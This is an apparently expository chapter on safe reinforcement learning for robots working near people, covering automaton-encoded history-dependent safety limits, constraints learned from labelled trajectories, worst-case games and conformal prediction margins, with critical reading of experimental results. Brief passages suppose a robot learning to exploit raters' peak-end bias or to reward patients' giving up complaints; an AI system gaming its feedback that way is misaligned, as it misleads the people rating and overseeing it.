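A person's memory can change what counts as harm, as well as what the person does next. A patient in a hospital corridor may not mind a delivery robot passing within half a metre. If the robot does it again two minutes later, the patient may feel unsafe, although the second pass looked just like the first. An ordinary cost limit caps the sum of the costs of each step, so two close passes count the same whether they come two minutes or two hours apart.

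A promise can also make a later action unsafe. Driving through a doorway is harmless in itself, but not if the robot has just displayed "after you" to someone. Strain accumulates over a shift, so a worker may safely lift any one of the parts a robot hands over, but not 400 of them. In all these cases the safety limit depends on history, even if everyone's movements are Markovian.

### Writing the limit as a machine

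If designers can state the rule, they can build a small automaton to track it. An automaton has a fixed list of states and moves between them when certain events occur. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses automata to define rewards. A *reward machine* is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r⟩, where U is the set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state and F is the set of final states. The function δ_u gives the next machine state from the current one and the latest events, and δ_r gives the reward function that applies in each machine state. A separate labelling function L identifies which events have occurred.

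In their example, a robot earns 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to "has coffee" when the robot picks some up. Reaching the office then earns the reward. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with nothing. The reward for entering the office depends on the past, but it is Markovian once the machine's state u joins the environment's state s:

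$$p'(s',u' \mid s,u,a) = p(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{if } u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

For a safety limit, the designer can add a "violated" state and assign a cost of 1 to entering it. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of violating the limit during an episode, and the usual constrained reinforcement learning methods apply.

A designer can also block violations directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) use an automaton to describe unsafe sequences of actions, and a supervisor disables actions so that the agent never completes one. This works well for keeping promises, because the robot controls both the message and the movement, but less well for limiting close passes, because the person may step closer.

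### Counting the states for one rule

For a robot that makes one decision a second, a timer can track the rule "no second close pass within five minutes". The timer starts at 300 after a close pass and falls by one each second. Another close pass while it is running breaks the rule. The state machine needs one state for "no recent pass", 300 for the timer and one for "violated", or 302 in total. Combined with the 400 states of the office robot described earlier, that gives 120,800 states. A record of which of the last 300 seconds contained a close pass would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, but the timer is enough because only the latest pass matters to this rule.

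*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives a general construction for rules with deadlines and waiting times. Its *timed reward machines* are ordinary reward machines with clocks added. When time advances in whole seconds, each clock takes the values 0 to M, where M is the largest number in the rule, plus one value for any later time. Here M is 300, so the clock has 302 values. With three machine states (no pass yet, at least one pass, violated), the construction gives 400 × 3 × 302 = 362,400 combined states, three times as many as the hand-built version. Roy and colleagues prove that Q-learning on the combined states converges to an optimal policy under the standard conditions.

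The number of states grows quickly with the number of people. If three patients each need their own timer, the machine has 302³ states, or about 27.5 million. If there are several robots, they also need to share a timer. Suppose two robots each pass close to the same patient once within five minutes. The patient has had two close passes, but each robot's own record shows only one, which the rule allows.

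To speed up learning, both methods reuse each experience. When the robot drives for one second with the timer at 0, the algorithm also works out what would have happened with the timer at other values. This is valid only if the timer has no effect on how anyone moves. The formula above assumes this, since p(s′|s, a) does not contain u. But a patient whom the robot has just passed closely may press against the wall, so experience from a calm corridor would be misleading. Ordinary learning on the combined states still works if the timer captures everything the patient reacts to. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives the general condition, calling a machine "perfect" if adding its state to the current observation restores the Markov property. A machine designed to track a rule may not be perfect,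 because people may also react to events the rule ignores.

Automata cannot express every rule. For example, a reward machine cannot count without an upper bound, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note. This is rarely a problem for safety, since enforcing a rule such as "at most 50 heavy lifts" requires counting only to 51. Strain is harder to track because it varies continuously and falls with rest. A designer could round it to 100 levels, for instance, but would still have to estimate it. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes an assembly system that estimates a worker's fatigue from tracked movements. When fatigue passes a safe limit, the system gives tasks to the robot, then returns them to the worker once they have recovered.

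### Learning the limit from labelled episodes

People can often recognise an unsafe course of events without being able to state the rule it broke. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) therefore learn the limit from trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, each labelled safe or unsafe. A trajectory counts as safe only if every stretch within it is safe.

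Their safety model is a recurrent network that carries a summary h of the trajectory so far. At each step it outputs the probability that the step is safe, given the state, the action and h. The probability that the whole trajectory is safe is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log P_\phi(\psi_t = 1 \mid s_t, h_t, a_t)$$

Here ψ_t = 1 means that step t is safe, and φ stands for the network's parameters. Suppose a trajectory has 20 steps, and the model gives 19 of them a probability of 0.999 and one a probability of 0.05. The product is about 0.05, so the model classifies the trajectory as unsafe, almost entirely because of that one step. The network is trained only on labels for whole trajectories and must learn which steps explain them. It then produces a separate safety score for each step, which standard algorithms need.

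Low and Kumar then treat the choice of policy as a problem of probabilistic inference. They introduce a second yes-or-no variable for each step, which stands for "this step was optimal for the task" and has a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward. They ask what trajectories would look like if every step were both optimal and safe, and they choose the policy whose trajectories come closest to that distribution, measured by KL divergence. This amounts to maximising

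$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda \log P_\phi(\psi_t = 1 \mid s_t,h_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,h_t)\Big]$$

The first term is the task reward, the second penalises steps the model rates as unsafe, and the third favours some randomness so the agent keeps exploring. The derivation gives all three equal weight, but Low and Kumar add the coefficients λ and α because the terms can differ greatly in scale. The policy receives h as well as the state, so it can be more careful after a close pass than before one.

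The weight λ adjusts itself during training. The aim is for at least a share d of trajectories to be safe, with d = 0.9 in the experiments. An average of products is awkward to optimise, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition on the average logarithm per step:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\phi(\psi = 1 \mid s,h,a)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\log d}{T+1}$$

The algorithm raises or lowers λ, which works like the penalty on harm described earlier, to meet this condition. The condition is stricter than a limit on the average probability of safety because the logarithm penalizes rare bad trajectories heavily. If 95% of trajectories are certain to be safe and the other 5% have a 1% chance of being safe, the average probability is about 95%, which is above the target. The stricter condition treats it as only 79%, so the algorithm keeps raising λ.

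Low and Kumar tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with rules that neither the safety model nor the agent knew in advance.

| Tasks | Rule to learn |
|---|---|
| Three walking or running robots | A moving average of speed must stay below a threshold |
| A ball and a car, each moving in circles | No more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone |
| The same ball and car, running forwards | The same rule, plus a speed limit |
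| Navigation to a goal | No more than one step in a danger zone in the whole episode |
| Air conditioning | The server room must not be too hot for two steps in a row |

For each task, a script labelled about 400,000 trajectories collected from an agent that was learning without any limit. The trained safety models classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly. No existing method handled unknown rules of this kind, so the baselines were ordinary reinforcement learning with no limit and two reduced versions of the method itself. Each was trained ten times and tested on 100 new trajectories at a time, with a target of at most 10% violating the true rule.

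The violation rates appear as learning curves, not in a table. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward but settled on unsafe behaviour, while the full method converged to policies that Low and Kumar judge both safe and good at the task. A version whose policy did not receive h as an input was decent on most tasks but did worse on Walker, Hopper and Car-Circle. A version that adjusted λ using the original condition instead of the stricter one missed the target on every task.

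This is good evidence that a network can learn a rule that depends on past events and that a policy can follow it. It shows little about people, because no person supplied a label or took part in a task. The rules were also exact and never changed. Few projects could get people to label 400,000 trajectories.

### Fewer labels, and one test with a person

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) reduces the number of labels needed. It collects new labels while the policy learns, choosing the trajectories whose estimated cost is most uncertain. It also assumes that nothing later in the episode can undo a violation. Each step's score is the factor by which it multiplies the estimated probability that no violation has occurred yet. If a step lowers that estimate from 0.95 to 0.19, its score is 0.2 and its cost is −log 0.2, or about 1.6.

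On 12 simulated tasks, the method used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled trajectories, and its average cost stayed within the hidden limit of 25 on all of them. A simpler network that scored each step separately exceeded the limit on seven tasks. A standard method that was given the true costs and the limit still exceeded it on five, by small margins. But tracking these limits took less memory than tracking the moving averages in the 2024 tests, because each limit was a cap on a running total.

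Low and colleagues also ran a small test with human labels, in which a person watched a simulated two-legged runner and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled trajectories, the runner stayed up in 66.7% of test runs, compared with 50% for an earlier method and 33.3% for the simpler network. Each figure comes from only 30 runs. Falls are also easy to see, so the test does not show how well the method works for harder judgements, such as "that was one close pass too many".

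In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) use demonstrations instead of labels, all of them examples of the task done safely. People don't have to judge bad episodes, but somebody has to be able to perform the task. Low and Kumar argue that recognising an unsafe pattern is often easier than demonstrating what an expert would do.

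### Ratings that depend on what the rater has already seen

Before this work on safety limits, Early, Bewley and colleagues, in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), developed a similar method for rewards. A rater gives a whole trajectory a single number G, and the model explains it as a sum of rewards that depend on a hidden state:

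$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The hidden state h can represent something in the world that the agent's state omits, or something in the rater, such as a mood that earlier events have changed. A recurrent network learns both R and δ. While an agent trains, the network supplies rewards and adds h to the agent's state, which makes the rewards Markovian.

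In one of the five test tasks, a treasure gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key. In another, a spacecraft must land, wait 50 steps and take off again. The networks recovered the hidden rules accurately, and agents trained with them matched or beat agents that had direct access to the true hidden state and rewards. The method was designed for human raters, but the labels in these tests came from formulas because experiments with people are expensive, so the results do not show that it works with human raters.

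Real ratings may reflect biases as well as values. Early and colleagues mention the *peak-end rule*, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. A rater who follows it may forgive an early scare if the episode ends smoothly, which contradicts the assumption in *TraCeS* that violations are permanent. A learned model can reproduce that forgiveness, but we cannot tell from the rating alone whether the rater considers the scare acceptable or has half forgotten it. A robot trained on such ratings could learn to end every episode smoothly instead of avoiding scares.

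### Does repeated contact make people feel safer?

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, studied how safe 61 students felt during a simulated medical evacuation by a robot. The robot carried 31 of them as casualties, and the other 30 were bystanders. Each person took part in six trials in random order. The robot drove itself slowly in two, drove itself fast in two, and a hidden operator drove it in the other two. Participants filled in a questionnaire after every trial.

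The main measure was a safety index between 0 and 1. It takes the distance d between robot and person, subtracts a minimum distance and the robot's stopping distance, scales the result and raises it to a power ρ. The researchers fitted ρ to each person's ratings. For a stationary robot, with their example distances of 0.46 and 3.7 metres, the index is

$$\left(\frac{d - 0.46}{3.7 - 0.46}\right)^{\rho}$$

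At two metres, this gives 0.81 for casualties, whose average ρ is 0.29, and 0.49 for bystanders, whose average ρ is 0.97. A lower ρ therefore means more tolerance of a nearby robot.

Pandey and colleagues expected people to feel safer the second time they met the robot in each mode, but the bystanders' index stayed at 0.94 and the casualties' fell from 0.88 to 0.83 (p < 0.001, effect size 0.25). They conclude that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe, perhaps because physical contact makes people more sensitive to inconsistencies.

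However, the casualties' own average rating rose from 3.58 in the first trial to 4.11 in the second, on a five-point scale. The index may have fallen because the robot's distance or speed changed, rather than because people felt less safe. The researchers describe fitting one ρ per person across all three modes. If that value also covered both trials, only a change in distance or speed could change the index. The study is therefore weak evidence that repeated contact makes people feel less safe, and it shows that the result can depend heavily on whether researchers use a fitted index or people's direct answers.

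The difference between roles is clearer. On a scale from 1 to 7, bystanders rated their overall feeling of safety at 5.46 on average, while casualties rated theirs at 4.23. A limit learned only from bystanders' labels could therefore be too loose for casualties.

### When the standard or the situation changes

Learning a limit from labels assumes that the labels follow one standard. Suppose that in January patients object to a second close pass within five minutes of the first, but by June they object only if it comes within two minutes. A model trained on equal numbers of labels from both months, without the dates, will give a second pass after three minutes about a 50% chance of being acceptable. That estimate is wrong for both months, because patients would have rejected the pass in January and accepted it in June.

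Adding the date would let the model track the change, but someone would still have to decide which standard to apply. Patients may have learned that the robot is harmless, or they may have given up complaining. If they gave up because the robot kept passing close to them, retraining on their latest labels would reward the robot for making them give up, much as the recommendation app gained from changing its user's tastes.

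Low and colleagues acknowledge that drifting standards may need additional methods. They tested random labelling mistakes, which are a milder problem because they do not all push the limit in the same direction. With 1,000 labelled trajectories and 5% of labels wrong, average cost stayed within the limit of 25 on three of four tasks, but rose from 18 to 34 on the fourth, which used a hopping robot. With 20% of labels wrong, it reached 49 on that task. They call the method robust to moderate noise, which overstates how well it did on the hopping task.

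Even with perfect labels, the limit is reliable only for episodes like those in the data. A safety model that is right about 98% of recorded trajectories may be wrong about a kind of episode that was rare in the recordings. If those episodes earn more reward, the agent will learn to produce them all the time. Collecting new labels during training helps to correct such errors, but only after the agent has produced the episodes that the model gets wrong. Low and colleagues warn that early training can produce unsafe episodes.

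An engineer can check the finished policy by asking people to label new episodes. If they find no violations in 300 independent episodes, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That result applies to this policy, these people and their current standard, so the engineer must repeat the check if any of these changes. Where designers already know a rule, such as the one about close passes, they can write it as a machine and enforce it alongside the learned limit, so that changes in the labels cannot loosen it.

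## Planning for a range of possible human responses

A robot can have the right safety limit and still break it because it mispredicts the person. Some methods therefore plan for many possible responses instead of relying on a single human model to be accurate. The most cautious methods plan for everything the person could do. Others widen the robot's forecast when recent predictions have failed, or add a margin based on the size of past errors.

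### Preparing for the worst

Worst-case planning treats an encounter as a game in which the person is trying to cause an accident. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance between robot and person minus one metre, so that a negative margin is a failure. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as well as possible and the person does as much harm as possible. It satisfies the *Isaacs equation*, the counterpart of the Bellman equation for such games:

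$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max_{u_R}\, \min_{u_H \in \mathcal{U}}\, V\big(f(x,u_R,u_H)\big) \Big\}$$

Here u_R and u_H are the actions of the robot and the person, 𝒰 is the set of actions the person may take, and f gives the next state. From any state where V is zero or more, the robot can stay safe forever.

The equation contains no probabilities for the person's actions, so their behaviour doesn't have to be Markovian as long as 𝒰 is complete. The same was true of the reachability analysis described earlier.

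This protection can leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose a person can run at 3 metres per second and the robot can retreat at only 1. In open space, the person can reduce a gap of nine metres to one metre in four seconds, and the margin then turns negative. This happens from any starting distance, so no state is safe. The designer has to weaken the safety requirement, for example by accepting contact with a robot that has already stopped. The robot must then stop whenever somebody could reach it before it came to rest, so it may never be able to move in a crowded corridor.

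In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used simulation to measure how much such caution slows a self-driving car. The car has to get past someone crossing the road, who is either a pedestrian moving at up to 2 metres per second or a Segway rider moving at up to 8. In a version of the game simplified enough to solve accurately, a car that always guarded against both types had no failures in 1,000 trials but took 6.27 seconds on average. A car that trusted its best guess about the type took 4.49 seconds and failed in 11% of trials, by hitting the person or leaving the road.

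The full version has 18 state variables, too many for an exact solution, so the researchers trained the policies by reinforcement learning. Even with people who simply walked towards a goal, a little erratically, the worst-case car failed or ran out of time in 54.5% of trials. It also lost its guarantee, failing in 5% to 22% of trials depending on the simulated person. Hu and colleagues still describe this policy as safe, which their theory supports better than their results do.

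### Low regret is not safety

Another kind of worst-case analysis lets the opponent choose whole policies and bounds how much reward the agent loses by not knowing them. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies games of K episodes with H steps each, in which the agent never sees the opponent's actions. Before each episode, the opponent may choose any policy based on everything that has happened so far, but must keep it until the episode ends. This covers a person who remembers yesterday's encounter, but it covers someone who becomes frightened halfway through an episode only if the current state shows this.

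The usual measure is *external regret*, the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\text{Reg}_K = \max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V^{\mu,\nu^k} - V^{\mu^k,\nu^k} \Big)$$

where μᵏ and νᵏ are the policies that the agent and the opponent used in episode k. Earlier work had proved that, in the worst case, this regret is at least of the order of the smaller of K and √(2ᴴK). With 20 steps per episode, an agent may therefore keep losing a fixed share of the reward for about the first million episodes.

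Researchers responded with an easier benchmark, the *Nash value*, which is the reward the agent could secure against the worst possible opponent. Liu and colleagues propose a stricter version in which this imaginary opponent may use only the policies that the real one used. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\; \sqrt{LK}\big\}$$

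where C measures how much the opponent's policies vary and L is the number of times the opponent switches. For a person who changes habits four times in 10,000 episodes, the second expression is 200. The best earlier bound, which grows as K to the power of two thirds, would be about 460 however rarely the person changed.

A regret bound does not limit harm. If each collision reduces reward by one unit, a regret bound of 200 still allows 200 collisions. An agent can also have no regret while colliding often, if the best fixed policy collides often because speed adds more reward than collisions take away.

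Regret also leaves out how the person would have reacted to a different policy. Suppose the doorway robot earns 1 for getting through, 0.5 for waiting and 0 for a near miss. If it always waits, it earns 0.5 per meeting, and the person steps in half the time. If it had gone instead while the person behaved the same way, it would also have averaged 0.5, so its regret is zero. But if it had always gone, the person would have stepped in only 10% of the time, and the robot would have averaged 0.9.

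### Widening the forecast when the model fails

A robot can use an ordinary human model and keep track of how well it has been predicting. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied this to a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking. The drone's model assumes that the person wants to reach a known goal by the shortest route. For each possible step u from position x, Q(x, u) is minus the total distance the person would walk by taking that step and then going straight to the goal. The model gives the step the probability

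$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, whereas researchers had usually interpreted it as a measure of how rational the person is. In the model, every step is equally likely at β = 0, and the person almost always takes the best one at a high β. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step.

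Take a simplified case with two values, β = 2 and β = 0, which the robot considers equally likely. The goal is four metres ahead, and the person can step one metre forward, back, left or right. At β = 2, the formula gives a step forward a probability of 0.81 and a step to the left 0.086. At β = 0, each has a probability of 0.25. The person steps left to avoid spilled coffee that the robot doesn't know about. The new belief in β = 2 is

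$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.086}{0.5 \times 0.086 + 0.5 \times 0.25} \approx 0.26$$

The robot now gives a 61% chance that the person's next step won't be forward, up from 47%, so it plans for a wider range of positions. If the person then steps forward, its belief in β = 2 returns to about 0.52.

The planner rejects any flight path whose estimated collision risk exceeds 1%. To save time, it uses the highest risk at any single moment as the estimate for the whole path. A path with separate 1% risks at ten moments would have a total risk of nearly 10% and still pass. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

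Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. When people walked around a spill that was missing from the drone's map, a drone that adapted its confidence usually kept farther from them than drones with fixed high or low confidence, and arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the drone's model, the adaptive drone kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner.

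The method assumes that people do not react to the drone, and people in a recording cannot react to it. Confidence in the model also reflects only how well it predicted people under the robot's past behaviour. If the doorway robot has never waited, a model that predicts a 10% chance of the person stepping in will have been right for months, so confidence in it will be high. After the robot waits for the first time, the actual chance rises to 50%, but confidence falls only after the person steps in unexpectedly.

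### Counting on what the robot will learn

*Safety with Agency* (2025) describes two ways to make worst-case planning less cautious. One is to plan the task so that the safety system rarely has to intervene. The other is to adjust the safety system as the robot's uncertainty about the person changes. The method in *Deception Game* takes the second approach and also plans ahead for what the robot will learn.

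Its state z combines the physical state x with the robot's belief b about the person's type θ, such as pedestrian or Segway rider. The game is the same as before, except that the person may choose only from

$$\hat{\mathcal{U}}(z) = \bigcup_{\theta:\, b(\theta) \ge \epsilon} \mathcal{U}_\theta(x)$$

which contains the actions of every type whose probability is at least ε. With ε = 0.2, a car that gives the Segway a probability of 0.1 plans for speeds of up to 2 metres per second instead of 8. It does not rule the Segway out for good. The game also models how each movement would change the belief, so the plan already allows for the Segway becoming plausible again. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary worst-case planning.

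The robot may also act to learn something important. In one simulated trial, the person switched between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider to hide which they were. The car steered left, and the person's response revealed that they were a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed safely in front of them.

If the game is solved exactly, the car is safe as long as the person never takes an action that fits only types with a probability below ε. In the simplified version, where this assumption held, the car had no failures in 1,000 trials and took 4.73 seconds on average. When people could act like types with a probability as low as 0.05, it failed in 3.3% of trials. The table gives failure rates for the full version, with the share of trials that failed or ran out of time in brackets.

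| Simulated person | Car that trusts its best guess | Worst-case car | Car that counts on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary who keeps to the assumption | 40.7% (40.7%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Adversary who breaks it | 62.5% (62.5%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Someone walking to a goal, a little erratically | 10.3% (10.3%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

The learning car was safer and faster around ordinary pedestrians than the car that planned for the worst case. It failed more than four times as often with an adversary who broke the assumption. Few pedestrians try to deceive a car, but a person who remembers earlier encounters can break the assumption by accident. For example, someone who was frightened by another car yesterday may bolt today, even though nothing in today's encounter has made bolting plausible.

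*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) builds on this approach with a model that predicts the person's movements from the robot's plan. The robot can then make plans that rely on people making room for it. Safety therefore depends on predicting how people react to the robot, which is harder to learn than how they walk.

### Margins from past errors

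*Conformal prediction* takes any prediction method, good or bad, and adds a margin that covers a chosen share of its errors. Suppose a robot predicts where people will walk, and an engineer records its largest error, in metres, on each of nine walks:

0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 1.10

The engineer wants a margin that is large enough for the next walk with a probability of at least 80%. If the tenth walk comes from the same conditions as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth-smallest recorded error is therefore 8 in 10, and the margin is 0.60 metres. In general, with n recorded errors and an acceptable failure rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

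$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% the margin rises to 1.10 metres. For 95%, k would be 10, and nine walks are not enough for any finite margin. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 walks.

The method makes no assumption about how people move. Each walk contributes a single number, so a person's behaviour may depend on anything that happened earlier in the walk. But the walks must be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. A person who grows bolder from one walk to the next violates this requirement, and so does a robot that changes its behaviour after the recordings.

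Suppose the nine people walked past a parked robot. The robot then starts to drive, keeping 0.60 metres from each predicted path, and people swerve to avoid it. If the swerve adds half a metre to every error, only the smallest of the nine errors is still within the margin, so a margin meant to cover 80% of walks covers about one in nine. Recording nine new walks would give a margin of 1.10 metres. The robot would then take a wider path, people would swerve differently, and the new margin would be wrong too.

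*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. In its simulation, a pedestrian moves away from a car, but the predictor ignores the car. Margins calibrated only once were supposed to cover 90% of the pedestrian's paths but covered almost none. Recalibrating after every change of plan also gave almost no coverage at first, and coverage recovered only once the plan stopped changing.

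### A pedestrian model that has never seen a robot

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta et al., 2026) starts with a human model that uses history. Its pedestrian policy, P(u_H | x₀, …, x_k), predicts a person's next movement from the positions and speeds of everyone in the scene since the encounter began. It can therefore represent someone who reacts to something that happened earlier in the encounter.

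The robot has a barrier function h, which is the squared distance to the person minus one. To meet the barrier condition, the robot needs a quantity B to be zero or more, but B depends on the person's next action. The robot can calculate only a prediction B̂, so it requires B̂ to be at least λ, a safety margin. *Conformal risk control* chooses λ by limiting the average size of an error instead of how often errors occur. The loss is the part of the prediction error that the margin does not cover:

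$$\ell(\lambda) = \max\big(0,\; |B - \hat B| - \lambda\big)$$

The method picks the smallest λ that keeps the weighted average loss in the calibration data, plus a small correction, below α. The expected loss in a new encounter is then at most α + β. The β term allows for data that are not exchangeable, and is hard to calculate in practice. With a further margin of (α + β)/γ, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − γ.

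This further margin can be large. With α and γ both at 0.01, it is at least 1, and h reaches 1 only when the robot and the person are about 1.4 metres apart. The published step-by-step procedure updates λ but does not mention this margin. The guarantee also covers only one time step, so a 1% risk at each of 80 steps allows up to an 80% chance of at least one violation.

In the experiments, a network set λ at each step based on the current situation. The table shows the results of 100 runs in each of five simulated crowd scenarios.

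| Controller | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function that ignores uncertainty | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin adjusted at each step | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| Sampling-based planner without guarantees | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |

The adjusted margin greatly reduced collisions, and most robots still reached their goal. But Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it did not reach the intended 99% safety, which they attribute to the network's imperfect estimates of λ. They also warn that performance will get worse if conditions change after training.

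Gonzales and colleagues also acknowledge that the pedestrian recordings contain no robot. The policy can take history into account, but it has learned only how people react to other people. They expect it to carry over to robots because it uses relative distances and speeds. The calibration runs cannot test this, because they pair the robot with the same simulated pedestrians. If people step aside for one another but stop and stare at a robot, neither the policy nor the margin will reflect that difference.

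### Calibrating with people who react

One fix is to simulate people's reactions to each plan before carrying it out. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot makes a plan, simulates a crowd's response, uses that simulation to calculate margins around people's predicted movements, and plans again. In tests with ten simulated people, these margins covered 93% of movements, compared with 85% for margins calculated from a crowd without a robot. Both exceeded the required 75%, and success rates were almost equal, at 98% and 99%.

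The same crowd model controlled the people in both the robot's simulation and the test, so the robot had a perfect model of how they react. The probability of avoiding everyone is guaranteed to be at least 1 − αNT, where N is the number of people and T is the number of steps ahead. At these settings (α = 0.05, ten people and five steps), that bound is −1.5, so it guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee would need α = 0.001 and at least 999 calibration samples.

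Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead recalibrate after each deployment and change the margins gradually. They prove that the margins settle if any change in them leads to a smaller change in the margins the next data would require. In simulations with two vehicles, calibrating only once was too cautious. It missed 0.3% of positions when the target was at most 15%, and the vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of runs, compared with 96.5% for repeated calibration. With three vehicles, calibrating once missed 40.4% of positions when the target was 10%. Ignoring reactions can therefore make the margins too wide or too narrow. Repeated calibration missed 11%, but its margins began to change again when they ran it for longer.

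Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want the margin to be valid from the first run with each new plan. If q is the margin that the latest data require and r the one in use, the next margin r′ must satisfy

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|$$

where κ limits how much people's movements change when the margin, and therefore the plan, changes. Suppose the robot starts with a cautious 2 metres, the data require only 0.8, and κ is 0.25. The smallest allowed margin is 1.04 metres, because changing it by 0.96 could add 0.24 to people's deviations. In the car and pedestrian simulation, this rule kept coverage at the 90% target while the margin shrank to about 0.78.

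The proof requires a safe starting margin and a known limit on how strongly people react. A pedestrian who suddenly runs when a car comes too close may exceed any such limit. The rule also needs fresh data from independent runs under each plan (1,000 runs per update in this simulation). People who remember the old plan break that condition even if they react mildly, because at first they are still responding to it.

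*When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses the broader problem of traffic density, visibility, social norms or the way agents affect one another changing between calibration and use. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) returns to the car that counts on learning and checks it by simulation. As in the earlier check on a finished policy, 300 runs without a failure show a failure rate below about 1%. If one run fails, the engineer needs 473 runs in total to show the same rate. Hu limits both this check and the use of the controller to situations where the robot is likely to identify the person's type correctly. This certifies a larger range of safe situations than checking all situations together, because a few inference failures would then tighten the limits everywhere. The certificate applies to people who behave like the simulated ones.

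### What each approach guarantees, and at what price

| Approach | Guarantee | People it covers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Safety at all times, if the game is solved exactly | Anyone whose actions are in the set, whatever they remember | 40% more time than trusting the best guess in the simple test of Hu and colleagues; most trials unfinished in the full one |
| Low regret (Liu and colleagues) | A limit on lost reward, none on harm | Anyone who keeps one policy per episode | Possibly many accidents while learning |
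| Adjustable confidence (Fisac and colleagues) | An estimated collision risk below 1% | People who do not react to the robot | Little; often faster than fixed confidence |
| Counting on learning (Hu and colleagues) | Safety at all times, if the game is solved exactly | People whose actions fit a type the robot still considers plausible | 5% more time than trusting the best guess in the simple test |
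| One-time calibration | A chosen coverage rate | People who behave as they did in the recordings | Needless caution or too little, depending on how people react |
| Calibration with an allowance for reactions (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | A chosen coverage rate under every new plan | People who react smoothly and do not remember earlier runs | A wide starting margin and new data for every update |

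Only worst-case planning fully covers people who remember earlier encounters, but it is usually the slowest. Each of the other safety guarantees depends on an assumption about how people react, and the experiments barely tested these assumptions. The safety tests in this section used simulated or recorded people, except for a demonstration in which Fisac and colleagues flew a drone around a person.

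Robots can recover some of the lost time without weakening the safety rule. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) studied a real packing station where a robot arm slows down as the operator comes closer. When the arm filled boxes in random order, it ran at 60% of its normal speed on average and took 24.7 seconds per task. The researchers then trained a network on about 90 minutes of data to predict how much each box would slow the arm down. When the arm chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown, it ran at 74% of normal speed on average and took 18.6 seconds per task, a quarter less.

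The network's predictions depend on the operator working in a fairly regular way and not reacting to the arm's choices. If either condition fails, the arm may pick a box near the operator and lose time, but the safety rule still slows it down. An inaccurate human model does less harm here than in the other methods because the arm uses it to choose tasks, not to decide what is safe.

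## Training with simulated people

The packing arm learned from 90 minutes of data collected during work beside a real operator. An agent that learns by trial and error usually needs far more practice. Some agents in this section trained for 3 billion steps. At ten steps a second, a person would have to work for more than nine years without a break to train with one of them. Early in training, an agent also acts almost at random, which is dangerous around people. Most developers therefore train agents with a human model and bring in real people only for a final test, if at all.

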